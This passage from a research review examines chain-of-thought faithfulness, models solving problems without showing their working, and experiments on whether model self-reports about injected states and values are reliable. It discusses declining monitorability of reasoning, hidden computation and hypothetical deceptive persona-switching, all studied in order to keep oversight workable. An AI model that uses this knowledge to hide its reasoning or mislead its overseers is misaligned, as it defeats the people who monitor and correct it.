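which is about what the Gemma model achieved. The model could do this while staying silent in 87% of its texts. A user normally sees one text, and another that the model might have written doesn't make it more accurate. Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the silence to tight token limits, but they gave the models more attempts, not more room. They decided against forcing longer texts because that might have pushed the models into unfamiliar territory.

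The other tests show that chain of thought often helps produce the answer, rather than being added after the model has settled on one. But text can help produce an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Suppose a professor's remark leads a model to write "C is right, because copper conducts heat well", and this sentence then leads it to choose C. Deleting the sentence would change the answer, and mediation analysis would find that the remark acted through the sentence. A reader would still wrongly believe that the model reached C by thinking about copper and would have done so without the professor.

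As with the hotel near the station, the sentence about copper is faithful but incomplete if that thought contributed to the choice, and false if the model would have chosen C whatever reason it wrote there. Researchers could distinguish these cases by replacing the sentence with an irrelevant one, keeping the professor's remark, and checking whether the model still chose C.

Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that an omission alone doesn't prove a chain of thought false, and they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. But a chain of thought that leaves out an influential hint still fails a reader who wants to know what influenced the model, whatever the omission is called. Their argument also can't explain the contradictory pairs, where the problem is in what the models wrote.

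### Reasoning without text in 2026

All of these experiments involve questions that a model might answer without writing anything. The argument from working memory applies only to tasks that a model can't do this way, so where that limit lies has become a central question. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the limit as a *time horizon*, the time people typically take on tasks that a model gets right half the time. Researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

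The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, then found a larger increase when it gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got beyond about six minutes. At Redwood's rate of one doubling a year, that increase would take almost three years, though the rate comes from a broader set of tasks and may not apply to competition mathematics.

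The forty minutes a student needs measure a problem's difficulty, not the number of steps in its solution. A student may spend half an hour on false starts before finding the trick, while a model that has learned from many solved problems may find it at once. The network can also try several approaches in parallel. The result is therefore consistent with the theorems about fixed depth. But because a model can now solve a hard problem without writing out a derivation, a written derivation is weaker evidence of how the model found the answer.

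AISI also tested how well models follow instructions about what their reasoning text should contain. Recent models do this better than earlier ones, but they still struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions and don't measure how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these results as part of a wider decline in how well AI systems can be monitored. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that overseers rely on are weakening faster than they had expected.

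OpenAI's own researchers had come to a similar view three weeks earlier. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes models better at reasoning without text and what gives them more control over their text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase that control. Some changes in architecture improve reasoning without text, and so does lower *perplexity* in the base model, the model as it stands after pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text:

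perplexity = 2^H,

where H is the average of −log₂ p over the tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If H is 3 bits, the perplexity is 8, and the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

This link is more troubling than one with an optional technique would be, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. A plausible reason for the link is that human writing often leaves out the working. To predict the result that follows "it is easy to check that the sum is", a network has to compute the sum in its layers. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence of a strong correlation across models and asks all the leading developers to publish their figures. But this correlation can't isolate the cause, because newer models also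 tend to differ in size, data and architecture. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect stand-ins for how well an overseer can follow a model, but expects models to become harder to follow as they become more capable.

Astra's architecture was the subject of a public dispute in September. Shortly before the model's release, the news site The Information reported that it used *recurrent depth*, also known as a looped transformer (relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before writing the next token, so it can take more serial steps between tokens without adding parameters. Safety researchers said that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,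 had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to evaluate and report exactly this.

Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards models nobody can monitor. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he said that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The same article translates *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, an essay in which the engineer Sebastian Raschka argues that looping isn't the reason for shorter reasoning texts. He thinks a better model needs to write out less reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. Raschka accepts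 that Astra's documentation reports a decline in how well its reasoning can be monitored, but he sees no evidence that looping caused it.

Raschka's explanation accounts for the length of Astra's texts better than it accounts for AISI's result. A model that makes fewer mistakes will write less, but AISI measured what Astra could do without writing out any reasoning. If Pachocki's figure is right, extra depth probably doesn't fully explain AISI's result either, and most of the gain may come from what the network does in each layer. That would be consistent with OpenAI's finding about perplexity.

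Doubling a network's depth helps much more with some problems than with others. If every step of a calculation needs the one before, doubling the depth only doubles the number of steps the network can do in one pass, while writing a thousand tokens gives it a thousand passes. In a problem like the cups, the network can combine steps in pairs, so each extra round doubles the number of swaps it can cover. Twelve rounds cover 4,096 swaps, and 24 rounds cover almost 17 million. A modestly deeper model could therefore leave some kinds of working out of its text entirely while still having to write out others.

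## Whether introspective claims depend on the states they describe

When a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, an overseer can try asking it what it left out. The answer is useful only if it depends on the internal state it describes, and even a true answer may not depend on that state.

### Four criteria

Lindsey defines *introspective awareness* by four criteria that a model's description of an internal state must meet.

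- *Accuracy* means that the description is true. Imagine a model that writes "I'm sure" whenever its activations reflect doubt and "I'm not sure" whenever they don't. Its reports depend on the right state, but they are all false.
- *Causal dependence* means that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey calls this grounding, which has nothing to do with Kripke's grounded sentences. A model that writes "I'm a transformer-based language model" is right, but it learned the phrase in training and didn't inspect its own architecture.
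- *Internality* means that the state's influence on the report doesn't pass through text the model has already written. If researchers steer a model towards one subject, it may remark after a few sentences that it keeps returning to that subject. Anyone reading the conversation could say the same.
- *Metacognitive representation* means that the network registers the fact that it is in the state before it reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate activations that make the word "love" likely, and ask the model what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the stimulation supplies "love". The report is true, but the network may never have represented love as something it was thinking about.

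In 2025 Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed a weaker definition of introspection, which requires only that a report be accurate and that a causal process link it to the state it describes. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* contrasts this definition with "thicker" ones. In Comsa and Shanahan's example, on which Song, Lederman and colleagues based their temperature test, a model judges from the style of its own sentence whether its temperature is high or low. If the model is right, its report counts as introspection, because a different temperature would have tended to produce a different sentence. But the report fails Lindsey's internality criterion, and an overseer who already has the text learns nothing new from it, so most of the later dispute concerns the stricter notion.

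Lindsey concedes that his experiments test the fourth criterion only indirectly. He asks a model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because an urge to say "bread" doesn't by itself make it answer "yes".

### How concept injection works

Lindsey's method of planting known concepts in a model's activations is called *concept injection*. His main experiment has five steps.

1. **Extract a vector.** The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activation at one layer, just before the reply. The average activation for many other words is then subtracted, which leaves roughly what is specific to bread: v = a(bread) − average a(other words).
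2. **Add it.** While the model handles a different prompt, the researcher changes each activation h at that layer to h + αv. The number α sets the strength. The injection starts just before the question and continues through the reply.
3. **Ask.** The prompt explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's network, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.
4. **Score the reply.** A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, counts a success only if the reply is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept, and makes the claim before it mentions the concept.
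5. **Run controls.** The researcher asks the same question without injecting anything.

The order in step 4 matters because a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason could infer the injection from its own text. In one such reply, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

Lindsey tested 50 words on nine Claude models. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of runs when the concept was injected at a suitable strength and at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models claimed a detection in 100 control runs, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. At low strengths, the models usually detected nothing. At high strengths, the concept dominated the response, and a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were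 good for it. Sometimes a model denied detecting anything in words that reflected the concept: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

To test whether the model claims a detection only as an excuse to talk about the concept, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 runs. The models also added details, such as saying that a thought felt intrusive or stood out unnaturally. Lindsey couldn't verify these details with this experiment and thinks the models may have made them up.

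### Planted replies and silent thoughts

In another of Lindsey's tests, Claude read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but the researcher wrote Claude's reply for it, for instance "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called the word an accident. The researcher then repeated the test and injected the "bread" pattern while Claude was reading the sentence. Claude now accepted the word as intended more often, and invented a reason why it had thought of bread. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the reply didn't have this effect.

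Claude's claim that it had meant to say "bread" was false, because the researcher had written the word. But the claim depended on an earlier internal state. If Claude had judged only from the text whether "bread" was a likely reply, the injection should have made no difference. The test worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

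Lindsey also asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The activation pattern for aquariums was stronger when models were told to think about them than when they were told not to, though it often stayed above its normal level in both cases. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded by the last layer and did not show up in the text. This shows that models have some control over an internal state, but they could have that control without being able to report the state.

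### Does injection simply make "yes" likelier?

A model that says "yes" to everything would appear to detect every injection. The control runs rule this out, but the injection itself could make the model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Counting answers can miss such a shift. Let

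D = log P("yes") − log P("no").

If D starts at −4, raising it by 4 increases the chance of "yes" from about 2% to 50%. If D starts at −10, as it might when the question is whether the Earth is flat, the same rise increases the chance only from 0.005% to 0.25%, and the model still answers "no". The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* makes this objection and recommends comparing the shifts in D instead.

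Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised D by 3.19 when the question was about injected thoughts, and by 3.22 when it was about an unrelated matter, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. For this model and this question, the apparent introspection was entirely a shift towards "yes".

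The results in *Introspection or entropy?* are less uniform. Across 14 open models, injection moved answers to the question about injections no further towards "yes", on average, than answers to the factual questions. The gap between the two shifts ranged from +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one. The post also reversed the questions, asking whether this was a run without an injection, or whether the Earth was round. Injection often made models less sure of an obvious "yes" too, so it seems to weaken confident answers, whether "yes" or "no". Several models didn't fit the pattern, including one that became more inclined to say that nothing had been injected.

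Results from larger models are harder to explain this way. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Injection lowered the odds of "yes" on simple questions whose answer was "no". But when they asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection, it answered "yes" as often as it did about itself for injections at many layers. They attributed the results at those layers to a bias and focused on the remaining layers. At one setting in those remaining layers, Qwen still agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injections more often than it agreed with either of those statements, so some of the effect remains after this control, though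 less than the raw detection rate suggests.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used a different test on Gemma 3 27B. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between the two vectors, then the opposite of that difference. If detection came from a single "say yes" direction in the activations, the two injections couldn't both trigger it. In 23.3% of pairs, both led the model to report an injection. This is evidence against a single direction, but weaker evidence against the idea that any disturbance weakens a confident "no", because a disturbance can do that in either direction.

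### Detecting something and guessing what

A report of an injected thought about bread contains two claims, that something was injected and that it concerned bread. Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect an injection without identifying the concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming the concept. Neither model reported an injection in its control runs (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

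Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. With "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the model had partial access to the injected content, its mistakes should be related to that content, such as "lava" for "volcanoes".

The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies, while correct ones came later, after as many as 43 words on average for some layers. In most of the experiments the injection continued while the model wrote, so it had time to steer the text toward the right word. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the question, the detection rate hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. The injection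 may therefore supply the correct word, as the stimulation does in the "love" example.

*Introspection or entropy?* tested more directly whether models can identify an injected concept, by asking them about either that concept or a different one. A model that can identify the concept should answer "yes" to "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" when the injection was "oceans", and "no" when it was "masquerades". None of the 14 models showed a significant difference between the two cases.

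*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit et al., 2026), however, provides evidence that such claims can depend on the states they describe. Kulveit and colleagues injected one of nine concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the earlier context, and stopped before it answered. They then measured how much information the model's choice among the nine concepts gave about which one they had injected. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The model reached 0.61 bits, and 1.05 bits when the prompt explained how introspection in such a model could work. Both scores are far from perfect, but the model would have scored zero if it had detected only a general disturbance.

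Lederman and Mahowald reply that an earlier injection can leave traces that raise the probability of the corresponding word, without the model recognising those traces as an injected thought. On their view, detecting that something is wrong is genuine introspection, but the model then makes up the content, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made up reasons. Someone relying on the report therefore has more reason to trust "something was injected" than "it was about apples".

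### When the input is enough

Some experiments don't alter the model. Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama models sentences about everyday conduct, each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and asked them to predict the labels of new sentences. The models did well above chance, which the researchers took as a sign that the models could monitor their own activations.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel tested whether the answers could be predicted from the sentences alone. They trained a simple classifier on the lists of numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. The classifier was at least as accurate as the model, although it had no access to the model's later activations. A label such as "high on this pattern" may follow from a sentence's topic, and a model can learn to predict it like any other category.

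In another version of the task, the researchers removed the link to meaning by shuffling the moral labels of the sentences. They trained a probe to find the activation pattern that best fitted the shuffled labels, then had the model predict the probe's output. The pattern was arbitrary, but it was still a fact about the model's activations, so a model with full access to them could have reported it. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

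This second control may be too strict. If models can report only part of what their activations contain, as Gurnee and colleagues found, a model could introspect on that part and still fail on an arbitrary pattern. The first control avoids this problem. It can't prove that the model relied on the sentences, but it shows that success on the task isn't evidence that the model did anything more.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which asked models to report how strongly they held to a known fact when the prompt contradicted it. A prompt might present Rome as the capital of France, for example. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" predicted how strongly a model held to the fact at least as well as Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did. Perhaps models hold more firmly to facts about well-known places, which would let the classifier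 make its prediction from the names alone.

### Prompts that look like injections

In Lindsey's experiment, the model can't detect an injection from its input, because the text is the same whether or not the researcher adds a vector. But the experiment has only two kinds of run, normal and injected. In the injected runs, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are both true, so the experiment can't show which of them the model is responding to.

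Singh and colleagues added a third kind of run, called "gaslight", which leaves the activations alone but uses a prompt telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's result with few false alarms in normal runs, but they also reported an injected thought in many gaslight runs. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama did little better than chance and favoured the answer that someone had altered its activations, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version.

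The models' reports therefore don't seem to track interventions on activations specifically. Whether this counts against introspection depends on what the models are supposed to be reporting. Telling a model to be obsessed with oceans also changes its activations, and the model would be right to call its state unusual. A person can tell that she is dizzy without knowing whether the cause is an ear infection or a fairground ride. Singh and colleagues accept that a model might similarly be able to really monitor its own states but be unable to tell what caused them.

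Their deeper objection is that even a perfect detector needn't represent its own states. They describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The rule would be accurate, internal and causally dependent on the state, yet it would represent its own states no more than a smoke alarm does. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, counts detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change through an internal route and doesn't simply translate the change into words. The two groups agree on much of the data but disagree about how much the fourth criterion requires.

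### Signals that never reach the answer

A model may also have the information and fail to report it. The *logit lens* applies the network's last step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to an earlier layer to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. Kulveit and colleagues used it on runs in which their Qwen model denied any injection, and found clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Explaining in the prompt how introspection might work raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in their larger models. In runs that ended in "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

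The largest negative study also found information that the models didn't report. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, for instance by changing single attention heads, and asked them whether anything in their computation had changed. The chance that an altered run received a higher detection score than an unaltered one was 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet in two models, a probe on the activations distinguished altered from unaltered runs with accuracies of 75% and 95.8%. A model fine-tuned for this kind of report correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. One Qwen model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but expressed less confidence when its computation had been altered (0.647, where 0.5 is again guessing).

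*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) examined a state closer to what users might ask about. Researchers injected "pain states" that changed a model's behaviour and that they could still decode at the point where its answer formed. After training, the model could name the state without error. Without that training, it reported the state no more often than in matched control runs, except in one comparison, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. A model's denial that it is in some state is therefore weak evidence that the state is absent.

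### Finding the altered sentence

A model can't get some questions right just by saying "yes" more often. Hahami and colleagues tested two such questions on Llama-3.1-8B, the same model whose "yes" answers were uninformative. They showed it ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

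The model could find the altered sentence only when the injection came in the first few layers. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 shifted its attention towards the altered sentence. The answer then built up over later layers, while the disturbance faded. An injection late in the network leaves too few layers for this process. The researchers think the model finds the altered sentence with the same mechanisms it uses for ordinary text, and has no special circuit for introspection.

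Zou and colleagues made the task harder by allowing the answer "none". They injected a concept at one of ten words, or at none, and read the model's choice from its first token. They repeated the test with six ways of labelling the words, such as digits or letters, in order or shuffled.

| Model | Correct word after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
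| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These averages include some failures. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of the runs without an injection. The researchers tested each model on the 300 concepts it had located best in earlier trials, so the results don't describe concepts in general.

When the researchers injected random vectors of the same length, the models located them less often than by chance, which seems to show that the models respond to a vector's meaning and not merely to the disruption it causes. But Ferrara points out that two vectors of equal length can disrupt the later layers to very different degrees, so a fair control has to match the disruption. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors if they were much stronger, though in only 9 of 100 runs.

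### From the injected state to the report

Two groups traced how an injection leads to a report. One of them, Macar and colleagues, broke down the computation of Gemma 3 27B into features and found two important kinds. Features in later layers, which they call *gates*, push the model towards answering "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of weaker features, the *evidence carriers*, respond to injections in particular directions and suppress the gates, so in effect the model answers "no" by default until enough evidence accumulates.

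To test this, the researchers reset the main gates to their values without an injection, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into normal ones, the model claimed an injection up to 25.1% of the time when there was none. They also made the model begin its reply with a claim of detection and tested whether it could name the injected concept. Resetting the gates lowered the rate of correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detection and naming rely largely on different parts of the network.

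Zou and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads. One group affects whether the model reports any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. Redirecting those later heads to a different word often made the model name that word instead. Macar and colleagues, however, found that switching off whole layers of attention made little difference to detection. The tasks differ, since the model in Zou's study had to choose among ten words, and it needs attention to retrieve information from a particular position.

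The default "no" comes from training. Before fine-tuning, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of runs whether or not there was one. OLMo models saved at successive stages of training could tell the difference only after they had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. But fine-tuning can also suppress true reports. Macar and colleagues suspected that training chat models to refuse some requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that is responsible for refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore be due as much to learned denial as to a lack of information.

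### What would separate the two readings

Shiller's December 2026 rerun of these experiments examined how much denials that stem from a model's trained identity affect the results. He doesn't expect current training to produce introspection. On that view, other explanations weaken the case for introspection if they account for most of the data. Someone who expects introspection to develop because it is useful would find the same data less damaging. Shiller doesn't claim to have settled the question, but he argues that researchers with access to closed models, which are the most promising candidates, now have to show that these models differ from open ones.

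A better behavioural test would combine controls that different groups have used separately. Researchers would inject "oceans" early in a conversation, stop injecting it before the question, and ask about either oceans or masquerades. They would compare the answers with those given after a prompt that evokes oceans just as strongly, and after a random disturbance that disrupts the output just as much. If the model only detects that something is odd, it should say "yes" about equally often in every case. If it can read the injected state, it should say "yes" mainly when the question names the injected concept.

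Success would still leave the objection that a simple detector could do the same. Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's states, which researchers could disrupt without disturbing the states themselves. The gates in Gemma come close, because resetting them removed about three quarters of the detections but only a fifth of the correct names. But many of these gates are also active around negative answers to ordinary questions. Researchers therefore need to measure how much an injection suppresses the gates when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat. If it suppresses them as much as when the model is asked about its own state, the gates are part of a general route to "yes". Suppression only on questions about the model's own state would mean that the network contains something that connects that state to the model's reports about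 it.

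## What a report about values refers to

When researchers inject a thought about bread into a model, they know what a correct report would be. They have less to check the report "I value honesty" against. It can't be true or false until someone specifies what "I" refers to and what fact about that thing would count as valuing honesty.

### What "I" could refer to

Suppose a user shows a chat assistant his novel. The assistant usually gives frank criticism, but as the conversation becomes more personal, it starts praising every chapter, including the bad ones. The user asks whether he can trust the praise, and the assistant answers, "Yes. I value honesty."

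If "I" refers to this conversation, the sentence is false, because the assistant has been flattering him for hours. If "I" refers to the persona that people meet whenever they use the product, the sentence may be true, since the assistant perhaps points out weak chapters in 97 of 100 test conversations. If "I" refers to the model's parameters, there is no clear answer, because the same parameters produce the frank critic, the flatterer and, in a crime game, a con man.

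David Chalmers divides the options more finely. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists four that he considers: the model itself, the hardware running it, a "virtual instance" that may be spread over several machines, and a thread, which is the sequence of instances that handle one conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to it, which leaves open whether it has real ones. On his account, the assistant's answer to the novelist is false because it is about something close to that evening's conversation.

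Murray Shanahan and his co-authors doubt that a model settles on a single character even within one conversation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the model to a player of twenty questions who never chooses an object. The player makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, and fewer objects remain possible after each answer. Likewise, the text of a conversation may fit both an honest character and one who only claims to be honest. Researchers can sample many continuations from the point where the model writes "I value honesty". If it stays honest in nearly all of them, the claim is true of nearly every character the model might go on to write.

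Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They consider it risky to attribute values to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a story. On this view, the "I" in a model's report about its values would refer to the Assistant.

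It is unclear how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network might be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it might be an alien agent with its own aims that only plays the Assistant. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which persona to use. Suppose a developer trains a system to keep people in an app, and the system learns to switch personas whenever a user loses interest. Each persona could truthfully say, "I'm not trying to keep you here," although the system as a whole is.

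A persona can also begin and end within one conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares two ways of counting minds, both based on regions of activation space that correspond to personas. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of one conversation in which a single region is active, so the novelist may have talked to a critic and later to a flatterer. On the *model-persona view*, the same mind appears in every conversation where that region is active. Whether "I value honesty" is true on this second view depends on which region was active when the model wrote it and on how that persona behaves with other users.

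Training can change a model's answer when it is asked what it means by "I", so the answer doesn't establish what its reports about values refer to. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models to identify with one of five things: their parameters, the running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. They then asked each model whether an identical copy running elsewhere was itself. Before training, fewer than 1% of answers were "yes". Afterwards the share was 70% for models trained to identify with their parameters and 0% for those trained to identify with the running process. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes similar research with six framings, including the character and the wider system around the model. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), Douglas and colleagues found that the framing can influence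 behaviour and self-reports.

The best choice depends on who is asking. The novelist wants to know about the persona in his own conversation. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know about the persona across many conversations and about anything in the system that might override it.

### Does a model have a self to report on?

Some philosophers think that none of these candidates is suitable. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that introspection takes time and therefore needs a subject that lasts, which language models lack. She draws on Jonathan Birch, who points out that a data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and a data centre in Virginia the next, with only the transcript connecting them. Birch compares this to a doctor who promises patients the "same doctor" at every visit because the next doctor will receive full notes. Zakharova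 compares a model's self-reports to a fictional character's diary, which can be full of convincing introspection even though the character doesn't exist and the author wasn't introspecting.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two copies of a model are much more alike than two doctors, because they have the same parameters and so respond to the same transcript in the same way. A second doctor with all the first one's memories and dispositions would plausibly be a continuation of the first. Keeling and Street concede that this reply doesn't cover services that send different messages to different models. For those cases, they argue that the user and the models create the character together, as players do in Dungeons & Dragons, and that it isn't inside any of the models. They consider the character real because people need to attribute beliefs and intentions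 to it to predict the conversation efficiently.

The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the assistant to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting although many machines run it. This shows that a virtual object can persist, but Birch could accept that and still deny that the assistant has a continuous mental life. A report about values can be true without one. "This cart contains three books" is true if the books are in the cart, whichever machine stores the list. Likewise, "I value honesty" can be true of a persona if it has a lasting disposition toward honesty, even if no subject experiences that disposition.

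Zakharova's other objection is about whom the report refers to. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed that someone who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry, but is it me?" Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*. Zakharova argues that introspection requires this immunity, and that reports like those in Comsa and Shanahan's temperature test lack it because the model could have judged another model's text in the same way.

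The philosopher Gareth Evans considered cases in which a person's apparent memories come from someone else's past. As Zakharova explains his view, these are not genuine memories. A mistake about whose past they show comes from a wrong source of information, so it doesn't mean that genuine memory lacks immunity to such mistakes. Lindsey's planted replies resemble such a case, because he supplied the sign of an earlier intention that led Claude to accept "bread" as its own word.

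A model that reads its own activations could report a real internal state and still attribute it to the wrong character. Marks and colleagues describe evidence that a network represents the Assistant with the same activation patterns it uses for other characters. If a pattern linked to dishonesty is active, the cause could be the Assistant's own intentions or a liar in the user's novel. Researchers could look for this mistake by having a model write dialogue for a reckless gambler and then asking about the Assistant's own attitude to risk. If the answers become more reckless while the Assistant's choices stay the same, the model has attributed the gambler's attitude to the Assistant.

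Such mistakes are a reason to test self-reports, but self-reports can still be accurate. Someone looking for herself in an old school photograph might point to her sister by mistake, but most people identify themselves correctly.

### Stated, chosen and encoded values

Even with "I" settled, researchers could look for a value in what the model says, in what it chooses, or in its activations.

A model's statements are the easiest evidence of its values to collect. A model that calls honesty important in a hundred differently worded interviews has a stable habit of saying so. But if valuing honesty meant only having that habit, "I value honesty" could hardly be false, so a useful test needs evidence besides the statements.

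Researchers can test a model's report that it values honesty by creating situations where a lie would please the user or help complete a task, and counting how often the model tells the truth. A rate is the right kind of evidence because a model can value honesty and still sometimes lie, whereas a single lie would refute "I would never lie". But the model may also answer honestly because it recognised the test or couldn't think of a good lie. Researchers therefore need to vary the reward for lying, how likely the lie is to be discovered, and how much the conversation looks like a test.

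A preference that developers train into the Assistant can evidently also affect what the network writes for other characters. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a *user* who was going to toss a coin to decide what to ask for. Heads meant a simple probability exercise and tails a harmful task. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The bias appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the pretrained model from which the developers made Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

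Researchers can also look for values in activations. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues on *persona vectors*, activation patterns for traits such as malice or a tendency to flatter. Researchers can make a model show more of a trait by strengthening its pattern, and training or a prompt can also strengthen the pattern. A pattern for honesty could explain why a model tells the truth in many situations, which counting its choices can't do. But the pattern may only help the model recognise honesty in others, so researchers also have to show that changing it changes what the Assistant does.

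Which of the three kinds of evidence defines a value matters mainly when they disagree, and the definition should then depend on the purpose of the report. A user who relies on "I value honesty" expects honest answers, so the model's choices have to count most, and activations are useful mainly because they help predict untested choices.

### Preferences that researchers put there

Researchers can test such reports more precisely by training a preference into a model and then asking about it. Betley and colleagues (2025) did this with broad tendencies in *Tell me about yourself*. Besides the models with an attitude to risk, they trained models on examples of insecure code. Nothing in the examples described the code as insecure, but the models described their own code that way when asked about it.

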